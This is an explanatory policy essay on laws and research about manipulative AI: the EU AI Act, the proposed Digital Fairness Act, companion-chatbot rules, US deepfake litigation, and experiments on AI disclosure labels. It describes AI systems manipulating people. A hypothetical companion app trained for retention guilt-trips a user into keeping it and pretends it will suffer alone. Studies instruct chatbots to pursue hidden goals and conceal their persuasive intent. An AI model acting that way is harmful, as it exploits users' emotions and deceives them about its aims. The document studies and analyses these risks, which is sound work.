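There is a reasonable case for exempting articles from AI labels when an editor has reviewed them. A label leaves readers to decide how far to trust an article, whereas a careful editor removes the errors for them. A publisher that wants to avoid the label also has to improve the article. The exemption also means fewer labels, which matters if too many would stop people reading any of them. Google has warned that overlapping labels and legal notices could confuse people, according to a news report by Hamit (2026).

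The drawback is that the two safeguards can fail together. If an editor examines the pool article but misses the false vote count, readers get neither a correction nor a notice that an AI system wrote it. Even if the review is perfect, anyone who believes readers have a right to know where a text came from will object, because readers still do not find out.

The exemption also makes disclosure harder to enforce. Unlike a chatbot without a notice, an unlabelled article is not in itself a sign of a violation. A journalist could have written it, or an AI system could have written it, with or without a proper check by an editor. A regulator would have to find out how the newspaper produced and reviewed the article. Providers must still add the machine-readable mark, which may help to show that an AI system was involved, but it cannot show whether a person checked the facts.

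Article 50(4) does not extend the exemption to deepfakes. If the newspaper illustrated its article with a realistic AI-made picture of protesters outside the pool, it would have to label the picture even if the editor had checked it carefully.

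## The case for banning manipulative AI by law

If a gym wants its chatbot to shame members into staying, a disclosure notice leaves members to defend themselves, and the employee who reviews the chatbot's messages works for the gym. A legal ban makes the gym and the company that built the chatbot responsible for preventing the manipulation. The EU has banned some forms of AI manipulation since February 2025, and China and some US states restrict how companies design companion chatbots.

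### Why supporters want a ban

Supporters of a ban first point to the company's advantage over the user. Daniel has one conversation about cancelling, while the company can compare thousands, find out which replies keep people paying and adjust the chatbot accordingly. Daniel never sees the other conversations, so he can't tell that the chatbot asks about the mirror whenever someone mentions a divorce. Even knowing this might not help him, since EU lawmakers noted in the recitals to the AI Act, which explain its purpose, that people may be unable to resist some techniques they are aware of.

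The company is also better placed than users to prevent the harm. It sets the system's goals, can test the system before release, and can fix a fault for every user at once. Car buyers aren't expected to inspect the brakes, and supporters see no reason to expect more of chatbot users, especially when the company profits from the fault.

Critics make the same complaint in the debate on EU consumer law. Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*, argues that the European Commission's latest proposals still leave too much responsibility to users. One proposal would let people switch off addictive features, but the Belgian MEP Kathleen Van Brempt objects that the design of these apps undermines people's ability to make that choice, according to The Brussels Times' *European Commission to better protect consumers from online scams*.

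A ban also protects companies that would rather not manipulate their customers. A gym that lets members cancel without pressure may lose money to a rival whose chatbot shames them into staying, and a law that applies to both gyms removes that disadvantage.

Finally, supporters appeal to human dignity. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) describe manipulation as reducing people to mere tools for someone else's ends. On that view, shaming Daniel is wrong even if he ends up fitter. The EU's ban is narrower than this argument would support, since it covers only manipulation that causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm.

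### Article 5(1)(a): harmful manipulation

Article 5(1)(a) of the AI Act applies to anyone who puts an AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it, so it binds both providers and deployers. Free and open-source systems are not exempt. To prove a breach, an authority has to show a prohibited technique, a material distortion of behaviour, an impaired decision, significant harm and a plausible causal link between them.

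**Technique.** To be banned, a system must use one of three kinds of technique. Subliminal techniques work outside conscious awareness, such as images shown too briefly to notice. Purposefully manipulative techniques typically undermine free choice by exploiting a person's biases, psychological weaknesses or circumstances. Deceptive techniques present false or misleading information. The European Commission's original proposal covered only subliminal techniques, and the European Parliament pushed to add the other two, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*.

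Despite the word "purposefully", no human has to intend the manipulation. A chatbot may learn to manipulate from its training data, or because people rated manipulative answers highly during training. The European Commission exempts incidental manipulation if the provider has taken appropriate precautions. Similarly, a chatbot that sometimes invents facts might not count as deceptive if its provider has warned users and built in safeguards, and if it is neither intended nor used for sensitive areas such as health or elections.

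**Distortion of behaviour.** The technique must have the objective or the effect of materially distorting what people do. Either is enough, so a company cannot escape the ban by showing that it meant well. The authority can act before the effect has fully appeared if there is enough evidence that it is likely.

The ban applies only if the system distorts a person's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision, leading them to a decision they would not otherwise have made. In the European Commission's interpretation, an informed decision requires understanding the options, their risks and benefits, and how the system might affect one's behaviour. Lawful persuasion falls outside the ban. Authorities normally consider how the average member of the targeted group would react, but they can consider a particular person if the system tailored its approach to that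 person.

The ban applies only if the manipulation causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, **significant harm** to the person or to someone else. The main kinds are physical, psychological, financial and economic. The European Commission would consider how severe and lasting the harm is, how many people it affects, how vulnerable they are, and whether small harms add up. A bruise is normally too minor. A voter who changes her mind after hearing false claims from a chatbot may have suffered none of these harms, so much of the political persuasion that Hackenburg and colleagues measured would probably fall outside the ban.

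The European Commission gives the example of a well-being chatbot whose provider wants to help people live healthily. If the chatbot exploits users' weaknesses and gets them to exercise without rest or water, and someone could foreseeably have a heart attack as a result, the provider breaks the law despite its good intentions, unless it took suitable precautions.

### Article 5(1)(b): exploiting a vulnerability

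The second prohibition covers systems that exploit a vulnerability due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. The authority must show that the system exploited such a vulnerability, rather than that it used a technique listed in the first prohibition. It must still show that the system materially distorted behaviour, or aimed to, and that significant harm resulted or was reasonably likely. But it does not have to show that the system impaired people's ability to make an informed decision, because lawmakers assumed that people in these groups are less able to protect themselves.

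An AI-powered toy that rewards children with praise for climbing furniture and handling sharp objects would be an example of manipulative AI. The European Commission thinks harm that would be minor for most adults can be significant for a child.

The short list of vulnerabilities includes extreme poverty and may cover temporary unemployment or heavy debt. It excludes loneliness because anyone can be lonely, but a system that exploits loneliness may still break Article 5(1)(a).

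### The maximum fine and the guidelines

A company that breaks either prohibition can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. That is the highest penalty in the AI Act and more than double the maximum for failing to give a notice required by Article 50.

The European Commission adopted non-binding guidelines on the ban in February 2025, two days after the ban took effect, according to *Prohibited AI practices* (Radel-Cormann, 2025). The guidelines favour a narrow reading of the prohibitions, on the grounds that violations interfere the most with other people's freedoms and carry the highest fines. Supporters of the ban might have hoped for a broader reading, since a narrow one leaves more manipulation lawful.

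### A companion app that uses guilt

Suppose a woman called Ruth has talked to a companion app every night for eight months and pays €15 a month for it. She is sleeping badly and seeing less of her sister, so she tells the companion that she is going to delete the app. It replies that it will be waiting alone in the dark, and that it had thought she was different from everyone else who abandoned it. Ruth feels guilty and keeps the app. The company had trained the companion to give whatever replies kept people subscribed, and nobody there wrote those lines or checked what the replies were.

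The technique is the easiest element to establish. The message exploits Ruth's guilt and her attachment to the companion, and probably deceives her too, since the company has no good reason to think its software will sit in the dark and suffer. It makes no difference that Ruth can see she is being made to feel guilty. The company would struggle to defend calling the message incidental, because it rewarded the system for keeping users and took no precautions.

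There is also good evidence that the message distorted Ruth's behaviour and impaired her decision, because she had said she was leaving and changed her mind right after receiving it. The company might answer that people often reconsider, and that she fully understood her options. An authority would have a stronger case if the company's records showed that far more people stayed after a guilt-inducing reply than after a neutral one.

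The outcome probably depends on the harm. If Ruth loses €15 a month and a little sleep, the company has probably not broken Article 5(1)(a). If she becomes dependent on the companion, stops seeing her sister and develops severe depression, it probably has. One example of significant psychological harm in the guidelines is a companion app that makes people emotionally dependent, with a risk of suicidal behaviour. However, the company would not be responsible for depression caused by something outside the app that it could not have foreseen, such as a death in the family.

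Article 5 also covers harm that is reasonably likely, so an authority could act even if Ruth herself were unharmed, provided the same replies were putting many other users at serious risk. It would need evidence about those users, and similar problems of proof arise in enforcement.

Article 5(1)(b) would add little, because Ruth's only relevant vulnerability is loneliness. If she were 14, the authority could rely on her age instead and would not have to prove that the message impaired an informed decision.

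### Consumer law and the Digital Fairness Act

Ruth might do better under ordinary consumer law. The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005 bans misleading and aggressive practices that are likely to make the average consumer take a commercial decision they would not otherwise have taken. An authority does not need to prove that anyone's behaviour changed or that anyone suffered significant harm. Keeping a €15 subscription or a gym membership can be enough, so Daniel also has a better chance here than under the AI Act. But the directive covers only what businesses do to consumers, so it would not help a voter misled by a campaign's chatbot.

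The European Commission proposed replacing the directive with a Digital Fairness Act on 11 November 2026. Several of its features would help someone like Ruth. According to *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* (Sibony, Esposito and colleagues, 2026), the proposal makes clear that continuing to use a service counts as a commercial decision, and that people can be vulnerable because of personal circumstances as well as age or disability. Loneliness might therefore count as a vulnerability, although it does not under Article 5(1)(b).

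Article 10 of the proposed Digital Fairness Act bans deceptive or manipulative interfaces, often called dark patterns. Jones Day's *European Commission Proposes Digital Fairness Act To Update EU Consumer Protection Law* (2026) describes these as designs that deceive or manipulate consumers or distort their economic behaviour. The ban also covers how an interface operates. A guilt-inducing reply from an AI companion might qualify, although the best-known dark patterns are features such as false claims that a product is nearly sold out.

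Breaking the proposal's digital rules would automatically count as unfair. An authority would not have to show that the practice was likely to distort the average consumer's decision. The National Law Review's *The Digital Fairness Act* identifies the current requirement to show this as a cause of slow and uncertain enforcement. Removing that requirement is the proposal's biggest departure from Article 5, under which both the effect on behaviour and the harm have to be argued case by case.

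The proposal also covers AI agents that buy things for people. If the company behind an agent is paid for proposing a contract, or has a conflict of interest with the seller, the agent must disclose this and ask the consumer to confirm the purchase, even if the consumer had told it to buy without asking. William Fry's *Digital Fairness Act Targets AI Agents* (2026) calls this the sharpest clause in the rules on agents.

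None of this is law yet. The European Parliament and the member states still have to agree on a text, and the rules would apply only 12 months after entering into force, so they are unlikely to protect anyone before 2028.

### Design duties for companion chatbots

Some lawmakers regulate the products where they think manipulation does most damage, rather than banning it in general. The European Commission took this approach when it proposed the KIDS Act in September 2026. Article 14 would require providers of companion chatbots and general conversational chatbots that minors can use to avoid features that simulate relationships in ways "likely to create emotional dependencies". According to *Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends. But How Do You Curb Dependency?* (Roeingh, 2026), providers would have to assess the risks before release, and all but the smallest would have to keep monitoring them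 afterwards.

Some harm from manipulative AI can't be seen in any single message. A companion chatbot might remember that a child was lonely yesterday, tell her that it missed her and promise always to be there. Each remark is harmless by itself, but months of them may lead her to rely on the chatbot instead of on other people. A legal duty that covers the chatbot's design lets an authority object to the pattern without finding one unlawful sentence.

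It is hard to decide when attachment becomes dependency. Comforting a lonely teenager is part of what makes a companion chatbot useful, and the same design may affect a 10-year-old and a 17-year-old quite differently. The proposal's rule on memory involves a similar trade-off. By default, chatbots could not reuse what a minor had told them in earlier conversations, because memory makes the relationship feel continuous. But a chatbot with no record of a child's suicidal thoughts from the night before could be dangerous, so the rule has an exception for safety. Roeingh also points out that Article 14 does not expressly address how companies train their models, even though training is one source of the agreeable, human-like behaviour the article is meant to limit.

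China's rules on human-like AI services took effect on 15 July 2026. The draft that the Cyberspace Administration of China published in December 2025 shows that a regulator can address design directly. It barred companies from designing services with the goal of replacing users' social contact, controlling their psychology or making them dependent. It also barred them from using "emotional traps" to push people into unreasonable decisions. Companion services had to offer an easy way to exit and stop promptly when a user asked to leave. The companion's reply to Ruth would be a problem under that last rule whether or not she came to any harm.

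An early version of California's SB 243, a law on companion chatbots, would have restricted rewards that arrive at unpredictable intervals, a technique used in slot machines, but legislators removed that provision. The final law relies mostly on notices and crisis protocols, although it also requires reasonable measures to stop the chatbots from showing minors sexually explicit images. In October 2025, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter bill, AB 1064, which would have kept companion chatbots away from children if they were foreseeably capable of certain harms, such as encouraging self-harm.

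Washington State went further in 2026 with House Bill 2225, which takes effect in January 2027. Operators must take reasonable measures against manipulative techniques that prolong an emotional relationship with users who are minors. The law's examples include a chatbot that simulates loneliness, guilt or abandonment when the user wants to end the conversation or delete the account. Ruth's companion did almost exactly this, but the requirement doesn't cover her because she is 41.

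The narrower rules are easier to apply. An authority needs no theory of manipulation to check whether a chatbot acts hurt when a child says goodbye. But a company can comply with a list of banned behaviors and still train its chatbot to keep children talking in some way the list does not mention.

### Harmful manipulation as a risk of the model

Many companies build their chatbots on another company's model. If that model has learned to manipulate users, hundreds of apps may do the same, and the businesses that run them may be unable to stop it. Under the European Commission's reading of Article 5, the provider of a general-purpose chatbot must already take proportionate precautions against foreseeable manipulation, such as safer design, restrictions on use and instructions for deployers.

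The AI Act places further duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose models, which it treats as posing systemic risks. It presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025, gives developers a voluntary way to show that they comply. It requires signatories to always assess four systemic risks: harmful manipulation; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; and loss of control over the model.

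The Code defines harmful manipulation as strategically distorting the behaviour or beliefs of large populations or high-stakes decision-makers through persuasion, deception or personalised targeting. A signatory has to decide in advance how much risk is acceptable, test the model, estimate the risk and reduce it if necessary before release. It then reports its reasoning to the EU's AI Office. This definition covers political persuasion much more directly than Article 5 does, and nobody has to identify a victim first. But a companion app that makes a few thousand people miserable might affect too few people to count.

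Akbulut and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, argue that Article 5 and the Code define manipulation mainly by its harmful outcomes. There are no outcomes to observe before a model's release, so they want developers to also measure how often it tries to manipulate people. They tested Gemini 3 Pro in nine experiments with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India, on public policy, finance and health. In one condition they told the model to use particular manipulative tactics to pursue a hidden goal. In another they gave it the goal without the tactics and told it not to deceive anyone. A control group read information cards instead.

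The model could change what participants believed and did, though the results differed between topics and countries. How often it used manipulative tactics did not consistently predict how well it succeeded. This makes testing harder for developers and regulators. A model that rarely uses such tactics may still be very influential, and a test on British attitudes to public policy may be of little use for predicting the effect of financial advice in India.

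### How Google DeepMind and OpenAI treat manipulation

Large developers also have their own safety frameworks, which commit them to extra precautions if a model becomes capable of severe harm. Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework in September 2025. A model reaches the threshold if someone could misuse it to systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, and severe harm could reasonably result. Google DeepMind describes this part of the framework as exploratory. The experiments by Akbulut and colleagues extend the company's tests on Gemini 3 Pro.

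The first version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, listed persuasion as one of four risks to track, along with cybersecurity, autonomy and weapons, including biological ones. The highest rating for persuasion described a model that could convince almost anyone to act against their natural interest. OpenAI committed not to release a model that still scored "high" or above on any of the four risks after safeguards.

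In April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from the list. The revised framework covers only severe harm, such as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, and OpenAI concluded that persuasion did not meet the criteria. It said it would address persuasion in other ways, including by banning the use of its products to manipulate political views and by investigating covert influence campaigns. It also argued that many of the challenges need society-wide solutions.

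This argument has some merit, because persuasion tends to work gradually and gives society more time to respond than a biological weapon would. But a ban on misuse doesn't address models that manipulate people without being asked to, and under OpenAI's revised framework a high score for persuasion would no longer delay a release. Because OpenAI has signed the EU's Code of Practice, it still has to assess the risk of harmful manipulation from the models it offers there.

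## The case for fewer rules

OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion for reasons specific to its own framework. Many critics of regulation, including technology trade groups, free-speech lawyers and the Trump administration, have broader objections. They argue that the harm is mostly hypothetical, that rules against manipulation also cover useful persuasion and protected speech, and that people already get more notices than they can use.

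### Harm outside the laboratory

AI companies that investigated covert influence campaigns that had used their models found little evidence that people widely shared the material, according to Bengio and colleagues. AI-generated material also makes up only about 1% of the content flagged as misleading on social media, as far as anyone has been able to classify it.

Sceptics can explain why large effects in experiments might not carry over to ordinary life. Reaching an audience has always cost more than writing propaganda. A campaign can have an AI system write 10,000 posts in an afternoon, but it still needs followers or an advertising budget before any voter reads them. Participants in an experiment also lose nothing by moving an opinion slider from 45 to 55. Outside the laboratory, people who change their minds can lose money or friends, and others are usually arguing the opposite.

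Evidence from the 2026 elections does little to settle the matter. During the Los Angeles mayoral race, individual supporters of Spencer Pratt, a former reality television star, made AI-generated videos showing him as a Jedi and as Batman confronting a Joker-like Mayor Karen Bass. National Law Review's *Don't California My Arizona* (2026) credits the videos with boosting his campaign. But a video can go viral without changing any votes, and presumably few viewers mistook these for real footage.

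Supporters of regulation can answer that these figures describe public posts, whereas nobody shares or flags what Ruth's companion tells her at night. Distribution is also no obstacle for a company that already has an audience, and ChatGPT had 700 million weekly users by the time of Bengio and colleagues' review. The 1% figure may also be too low, because deepfake detection software performs about 50% worse on real-world examples than on standard test sets.

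The review also describes people who developed delusions or took their own lives after long interactions with chatbots, although investigations were continuing. The sceptics therefore have a stronger case against rules on political content, where there is little sign of an effect, than against rules on companion chatbots.

Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" for lawmakers. If they act early, they may entrench measures that don't work, and if they wait for conclusive data, people may be harmed in the meantime. Anyone who wants to wait has to explain who would collect the data, since AI companies hold most of the conversations.

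### Persuasion that helps people

Another objection is that AI's ability to change minds can be valuable. In the best-known example, Costello and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 talk with 2,190 people who believed conspiracy theories, which lowered their belief by 16.5 points. One participant doubted that burning jet fuel could have melted the steel in the World Trade Center. GPT-4 agreed that the fuel burns well below steel's melting point, but explained that steel loses about half its strength at 650°C, so the towers could collapse without any steel melting.

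This is rational persuasion, since the participant could look up every figure. But the effect might not last much beyond the two-month follow-up, since the political shifts Hackenburg and colleagues measured in 2026 had mostly faded months later.

AI can also help the weaker party in a dispute. In one study that Bengio and colleagues cite, complaints written by AI were 9 percentage points more likely to win compensation than those written by people. If Daniel's gym overcharged him, he might want the most persuasive letter he could get.

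Existing bans don't prohibit any of this. Article 5 of the EU's AI Act allows lawful persuasion, and a notice at the top of the window would not have stopped GPT-4 from talking about steel. But the rules could make companies overcautious. With fines of up to 7% of turnover and no agreed line between persuasion and manipulation, a company's lawyers may prefer a chatbot that never disagrees with anyone about anything important, which would be safer for the company but would leave people's false beliefs uncorrected.

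How much society would lose depends partly on whether AI is better at spreading true beliefs than false ones. Bengio and colleagues report that researchers do not yet know. If AI is equally good at both, the conspiracy experiment shows how useful it can be to honest users and could be to dishonest ones.

### Content-based and compelled speech

Rules about persuasion are often rules about speech, and in the United States the First Amendment limits how the government can regulate speech. A law is content-based if it applies to speech because of the speech's topic or message. A ban on using loudspeakers to discuss the mayor is content-based, unlike a ban on loudspeakers after 10 pm. A ban that covers only criticism of the mayor also discriminates by viewpoint.

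Courts normally apply strict scrutiny to content-based laws, which means the government must prove that the law serves a compelling interest and that no less restrictive measure would do. Laws that compel speech, by making people say something they would rather not say, can trigger the same test. Courts usually apply a more lenient test, as in the Zauderer case, when a law requires a business to state facts about what it sells.

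California's attempt to regulate election deepfakes shows how demanding strict scrutiny is. In July 2024 Christopher Kohls, who makes satirical political videos, posted one, labelled as a parody, in which an AI imitation of Kamala Harris's voice called her "the ultimate diversity hire". Governor Gavin Newsom denounced the video and signed two bills on deepfakes that September. Kohls's lawyers sued within minutes, according to their own account in *Kohls v. Bonta* (Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute, 2024).

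One of the bills, AB 2839, banned realistic but false audio and video of candidates if it was likely to harm their reputation or electoral prospects. Anyone who received such material could sue. In *Kohls v. Bonta* (2025), Judge John Mendez of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California struck the law down on 29 August. He found that it discriminated by content, because it covered only election topics, and by viewpoint, because a deepfake that flattered a candidate remained legal. The law also treated speakers differently, letting candidates post deepfakes of themselves with a disclaimer while banning other people's.

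The law allowed parody if it carried a disclaimer, but the required text was so large that it could fill the whole screen. Mendez wrote that a compulsory disclaimer "would kill the joke". He also found the law too vague and barred California from enforcing it.

The ruling still leaves room for regulation. Mendez accepted that California has a compelling interest in protecting elections from deepfakes. He cited the robocalls before the 2024 New Hampshire primary that appeared to come from Joe Biden and urged people not to vote. California lost because its law covered too much. Mendez suggested that a narrower law could target false statements about when, where or how to vote, or speech that actually causes interference with voters. It could also allow lawsuits only by candidates who were harmed.

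He also thought California should have considered fact-checking and public education before turning to a ban. The Liberty Justice Center (2026), a group that litigates for free speech, makes the same argument in a brief on the second law, calling counterspeech a "viable and effective remedy". California's expert witness replied that deepfakes spread too fast for governments to counteract. Counterspeech also requires someone else to hear the original claim, so a fact-checker can't correct a false statement about rejoining fees that a chatbot makes only to Daniel.

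### The appeal and later rulings

The second law, AB 2655, required platforms with at least a million users in California to let people report election deepfakes, respond within 36 hours, and remove or label material that met the law's definition. Mendez struck this law down on 5 August 2025 (Bloomberg Government, *Musk-Challenged California Anti-Deepfake Law Struck by Judge*, 2025).

His reason was Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a federal law that protects platforms from liability for what their users post. X Corp.'s *Answering Brief of Plaintiff-Appellee X Corp* (2026) defends the ruling by arguing that removing and labelling posts are a publisher's decisions, which Section 230 leaves to the platform. California argues that its law gives platforms no such decision to make. Its appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states,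 was still pending in July 2026. The court could decide the case on Section 230 alone, so it may never rule on the free speech question.

Two recent Ninth Circuit decisions, neither about AI, suggest how the court might treat other rules on manipulation. National Law Review's *Ninth Circuit Limits California Climate Disclosure Laws* (2026) describes a ruling from 9 November. The court let California require large companies to report emissions from their own operations and the energy they buy, because these are facts relevant to commercial transactions. It found that the state probably could not make them report their suppliers' and customers' emissions, or predict the financial risks they face from climate change.

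By analogy, a notice that Daniel is talking to an AI system looks fairly safe, because it states a plain fact about the gym's own service. A warning that a chatbot flatters people calls for more judgement, so it may be harder to defend. The climate ruling was a split decision at a preliminary stage, and a higher court could still change it. The Ninth Circuit also has a case closer to AI, in which xAI wants to suspend a California law that makes companies disclose what they trained their models on, and a lower court has refused, according to Law360's *Calif. Tells 9th Circ. AI Disclosure Law Helps Consumers*.

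The other decision concerned California's ban on punishing employees who refuse to attend meetings about their employer's religious or political opinions. The state argued that employees needed protection because they depend on their employer for a living. The Ninth Circuit rejected this argument and kept the law on hold, according to National Law Review's *Ninth Circuit Keeps California's Captive Audience Ban on Ice* (2026). Courts might similarly reject a state's argument for restricting companion chatbots because users become emotionally dependent on them. The comparison is loose, since a chatbot message urging a paying customer not to cancel is not a political opinion.

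Arizona has a narrower law, which requires creators of deceptive deepfakes of candidates to label them during the 90 days before an election and exempts satire and parody. National Law Review recommends it as a model for other states. The law is less likely than California's ban to silence anyone, but it may do less to stop a determined liar. The penalty is $10 a day for the first fifteen days and $25 a day after that, so leaving a deepfake unlabelled for all 90 days would cost about $2,000. Even a factual label on political speech may face strict scrutiny, as it did in Mendez's court.

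### Too many notices

Google raised a more practical objection, warning that overlapping labels and legal notices could confuse people. Hamit reported that platforms had introduced their own labels before the EU's disclosure rules took effect. TikTok says it has tagged more than 3 billion videos, and Meta adds an "AI Info" label to some posts on Facebook and Instagram.

A hotel that posts an AI-generated video of its pool on TikTok may have to label the video as a deepfake. TikTok may add its own label, and a third notice may identify the video as an advertisement. A viewer could reasonably wonder whether the labels mean the pool doesn't exist. Labels may also make people doubt accurate content.

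Google made a prediction rather than a measurement, and it would bear some of the cost of the rules. It is still developing marking and detection tools. The European Commission shares part of Google's concern and wants notices to be proportionate. Fewer and better notices would address Google's complaint just as well as abolishing notices altogether.

Companies that operate across the United States have a related problem, because each state can write its own rules. Matt Schruers, chief executive of the Computer & Communications Industry Association, complains that some laws require companies to verify users' ages while others restrict the personal information needed to do so. He expects smaller businesses to suffer most, and thinks some services may withdraw from states where compliance is too difficult (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

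The CCIA estimates that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), most of this would be extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption, and the estimate depends on the trade group's own assumptions.

### Federal policy on state AI laws

The Trump administration wants a single, light national standard that would preempt, or override, state AI laws, but it had not got one by the end of November 2026. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill.

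President Trump signed an executive order in December 2025 that set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also denied some federal broadband money to states with "onerous" AI laws. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission sought comments on a proposed statement that federal rules already override conflicting state laws such as Colorado's AI Act. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, replies that neither the president nor the commission has the power to cancel state laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

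Political pressure can still stop a bill. In February 2026 the White House told Utah's Senate leader that it was "categorically opposed" to a bill whose requirements included child protection plans for large chatbots. The bill had cleared a House committee without dissent, but it died in the state Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

Congress could override state laws by statute. In June, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan proposed a draft bill that would do so for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Doug Fiefia, the Republican sponsor of the Utah bill, objected that "three years is a lifetime in AI".

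The FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte and Trahan introduced in July, is narrower. It would stop states from giving developers of the largest models additional duties on risk transparency, audits and incident reporting, but would preserve state protections for minors and state rules for businesses that deploy AI. Most state laws on companion chatbots would therefore probably survive, unless courts read "developer" broadly enough to include the companies that run the chatbots.

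Democrats won majorities in both houses of Congress in November 2026, which makes broad preemption less likely. Trahan is now rewriting the bill to override only state laws weaker than the federal one (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Obernolte has not agreed to the changes. The new version would give every state the same minimum, but companies would still have to follow stricter rules in states that adopted them.

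## Does disclosure make AI less persuasive?

Supporters of disclosure expect people to rely less on a message, or at least to weigh it more carefully, once they know that AI produced it. Several research teams have tested this by showing people the same message, video or chatbot with different notices. In most of the experiments on written arguments and chatbots, saying only that AI was involved made little difference. Telling people the chatbot's goal had a much larger effect.

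### Labels that say only "AI"

In *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects* (2026), Gallegos, Shani and colleagues gave 1,601 Americans an AI-written argument for one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. The researchers told some readers that an expert AI model had generated the text and others that a human policy expert had written it. The rest saw no label. Everyone rated their support for the policy from 0 to 100 before and after reading.

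Support rose by an average of 9.74 points across the three groups, which saw an AI label, a human label or no label. The AI-label and no-label groups differed by only 0.1 points. The human label did about one point better than the AI label, a difference that could be due to chance. Disbelief doesn't explain these results, since 92% of the people who saw a label believed it. Older participants were a partial exception, as the AI label did about three points worse than the human label among them.

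The conditions may have favoured the AI. The researchers chose issues on which few people had firm views, corrected factual errors in the messages by hand, and called the model an "expert", which a legally required label would not do. The results also reflect what Americans thought of AI in 2024.

Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, had GPT-4o argue with 955 people about a conspiracy theory or some other belief that experts reject. They introduced it to some people as an AI and to others as an "expert". Confidence in the conspiracy theories fell by 10 points and confidence in the other beliefs by 5. Neither drop depended significantly on how the researchers had introduced the chatbot.

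Not everyone in the "expert" group believed they were talking to a human. In comments afterwards, 45% clearly described a human partner and 21% suspected an AI, while the rest wrote too little to tell. Excluding those who suspected an AI did not change the result. Similarly, *Can AI Generate Useful Messages for Smoking Cessation Campaigns?* summarises an earlier review by Huang and Wang of 121 experiments with 53,977 people, in which AI and human communicators were about equally good at changing attitudes.

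The main evidence on the other side comes from *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs* (Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues, 2026). The study used a similar method for conspiracy theories about COVID-19, but told some participants that the chatbot was a person, such as a journalist or a trainee social worker. Those participants' confidence in the theory fell by about 13 points, compared with 7 points for participants who knew they were talking to a chatbot. The researchers had predicted the opposite because they expected people to see a machine as impartial, but participants rated the supposed human as more neutral.

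Ballot and colleagues suggest that people pay more attention to the source when the subject is their health, and that they may have become warier of chatbots since Boissin and colleagues ran their experiment. The exclusion of 87 people who doubted that their partner was human may also have contributed. Those who remained may have been more trusting in general, although they resembled the excluded group in age, education and initial belief.

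If the finding holds up, telling people they are talking to an AI could matter a good deal where they would otherwise think it was human, but it would matter much less where the chatbot is obviously an AI.

### Disclosing what the chatbot is for

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, compared an identity disclosure with an intent disclosure in one experiment. In the last week of July 2026, just before the EU's chatbot notice became compulsory, 1,500 UK adults talked with a chatbot that argued for a policy on behalf of a campaign. The chatbot followed the fact-heavy instructions that had worked best for Hackenburg and colleagues in 2025, which included not revealing that it was trying to persuade anyone.

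One group saw no notice. Another saw a card with the EU's "AI generated" badge and a notice that they were about to talk to an AI chatbot, not a person. The card stayed on screen for at least ten seconds, and banners repeated the notice throughout the conversation. The last group saw the same card with three additions: the statement "This chatbot is instructed to change your opinion", the position the chatbot would argue for, and the text of its instructions, including the order to hide its goal. The chatbot had no information about which notice, if any, a participant had seen.

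| Notice | Average rise in support for the policy, in points |
|---|---|
| None | 12.6 |
| AI identity | 13.1 |
| AI identity, intent and instructions | 6.3 |

An experiment with too few participants can miss a real effect, so the small gap between the first two groups does not by itself show that the identity notice was useless. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr therefore ran an equivalence test. Before collecting data, they decided that a difference of less than 3.7 points in either direction would be too small to matter, and the results ruled out anything larger. After adjusting for people's initial opinions, the plausible effect of the notice ranged from a reduction of about 2 points to an increase of about 2 points. An identity notice might still have some effect, but it is unlikely to remove more than a sixth of the chatbot's influence.

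The notice gave people almost no new information. When the researchers asked participants whom they had talked to, 98% to 99% of every group said an AI chatbot, including the group that saw no notice. Almost 30% of that group wrongly remembered seeing an AI label. Of the participants who were shown the notice, 98% recalled it afterwards, so few had overlooked it.

The intent disclosure cut the chatbot's influence roughly in half. The estimated reduction varied across the 60 policy issues, but the chatbot lost influence on all of them. People who saw the disclosure were more aware that someone was trying to persuade them and argued back more in their heads. In their messages, 15.5% openly disagreed with the chatbot at least once, compared with about 7% in the other groups. They did not become significantly angrier, and they kept talking slightly longer than people who saw no notice. These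 results fit Friestad and Wright's theory that people respond differently once they recognise a persuasion attempt.

About a fifth of the people who saw the intent disclosure could not recall it later. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr estimate that the disclosure reduced the shift by about 8.6 points among those who took it in, though they did not plan this analysis in advance.

### What the intent disclosure leaves open

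The disclosure covered the chatbot's aim, its method and its instruction to conceal the aim, so the experiment cannot separate their effects. People who learn that a campaign told its chatbot to hide something have good reason to distrust the campaign. An honest campaign would have no such instruction to disclose, so its notice might reduce persuasion less.

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr also warn that the effect may weaken as people get used to such notices. Their participants saw the disclosure for the first time, had to wait ten seconds before they could continue, and gave their opinions immediately after the conversation.

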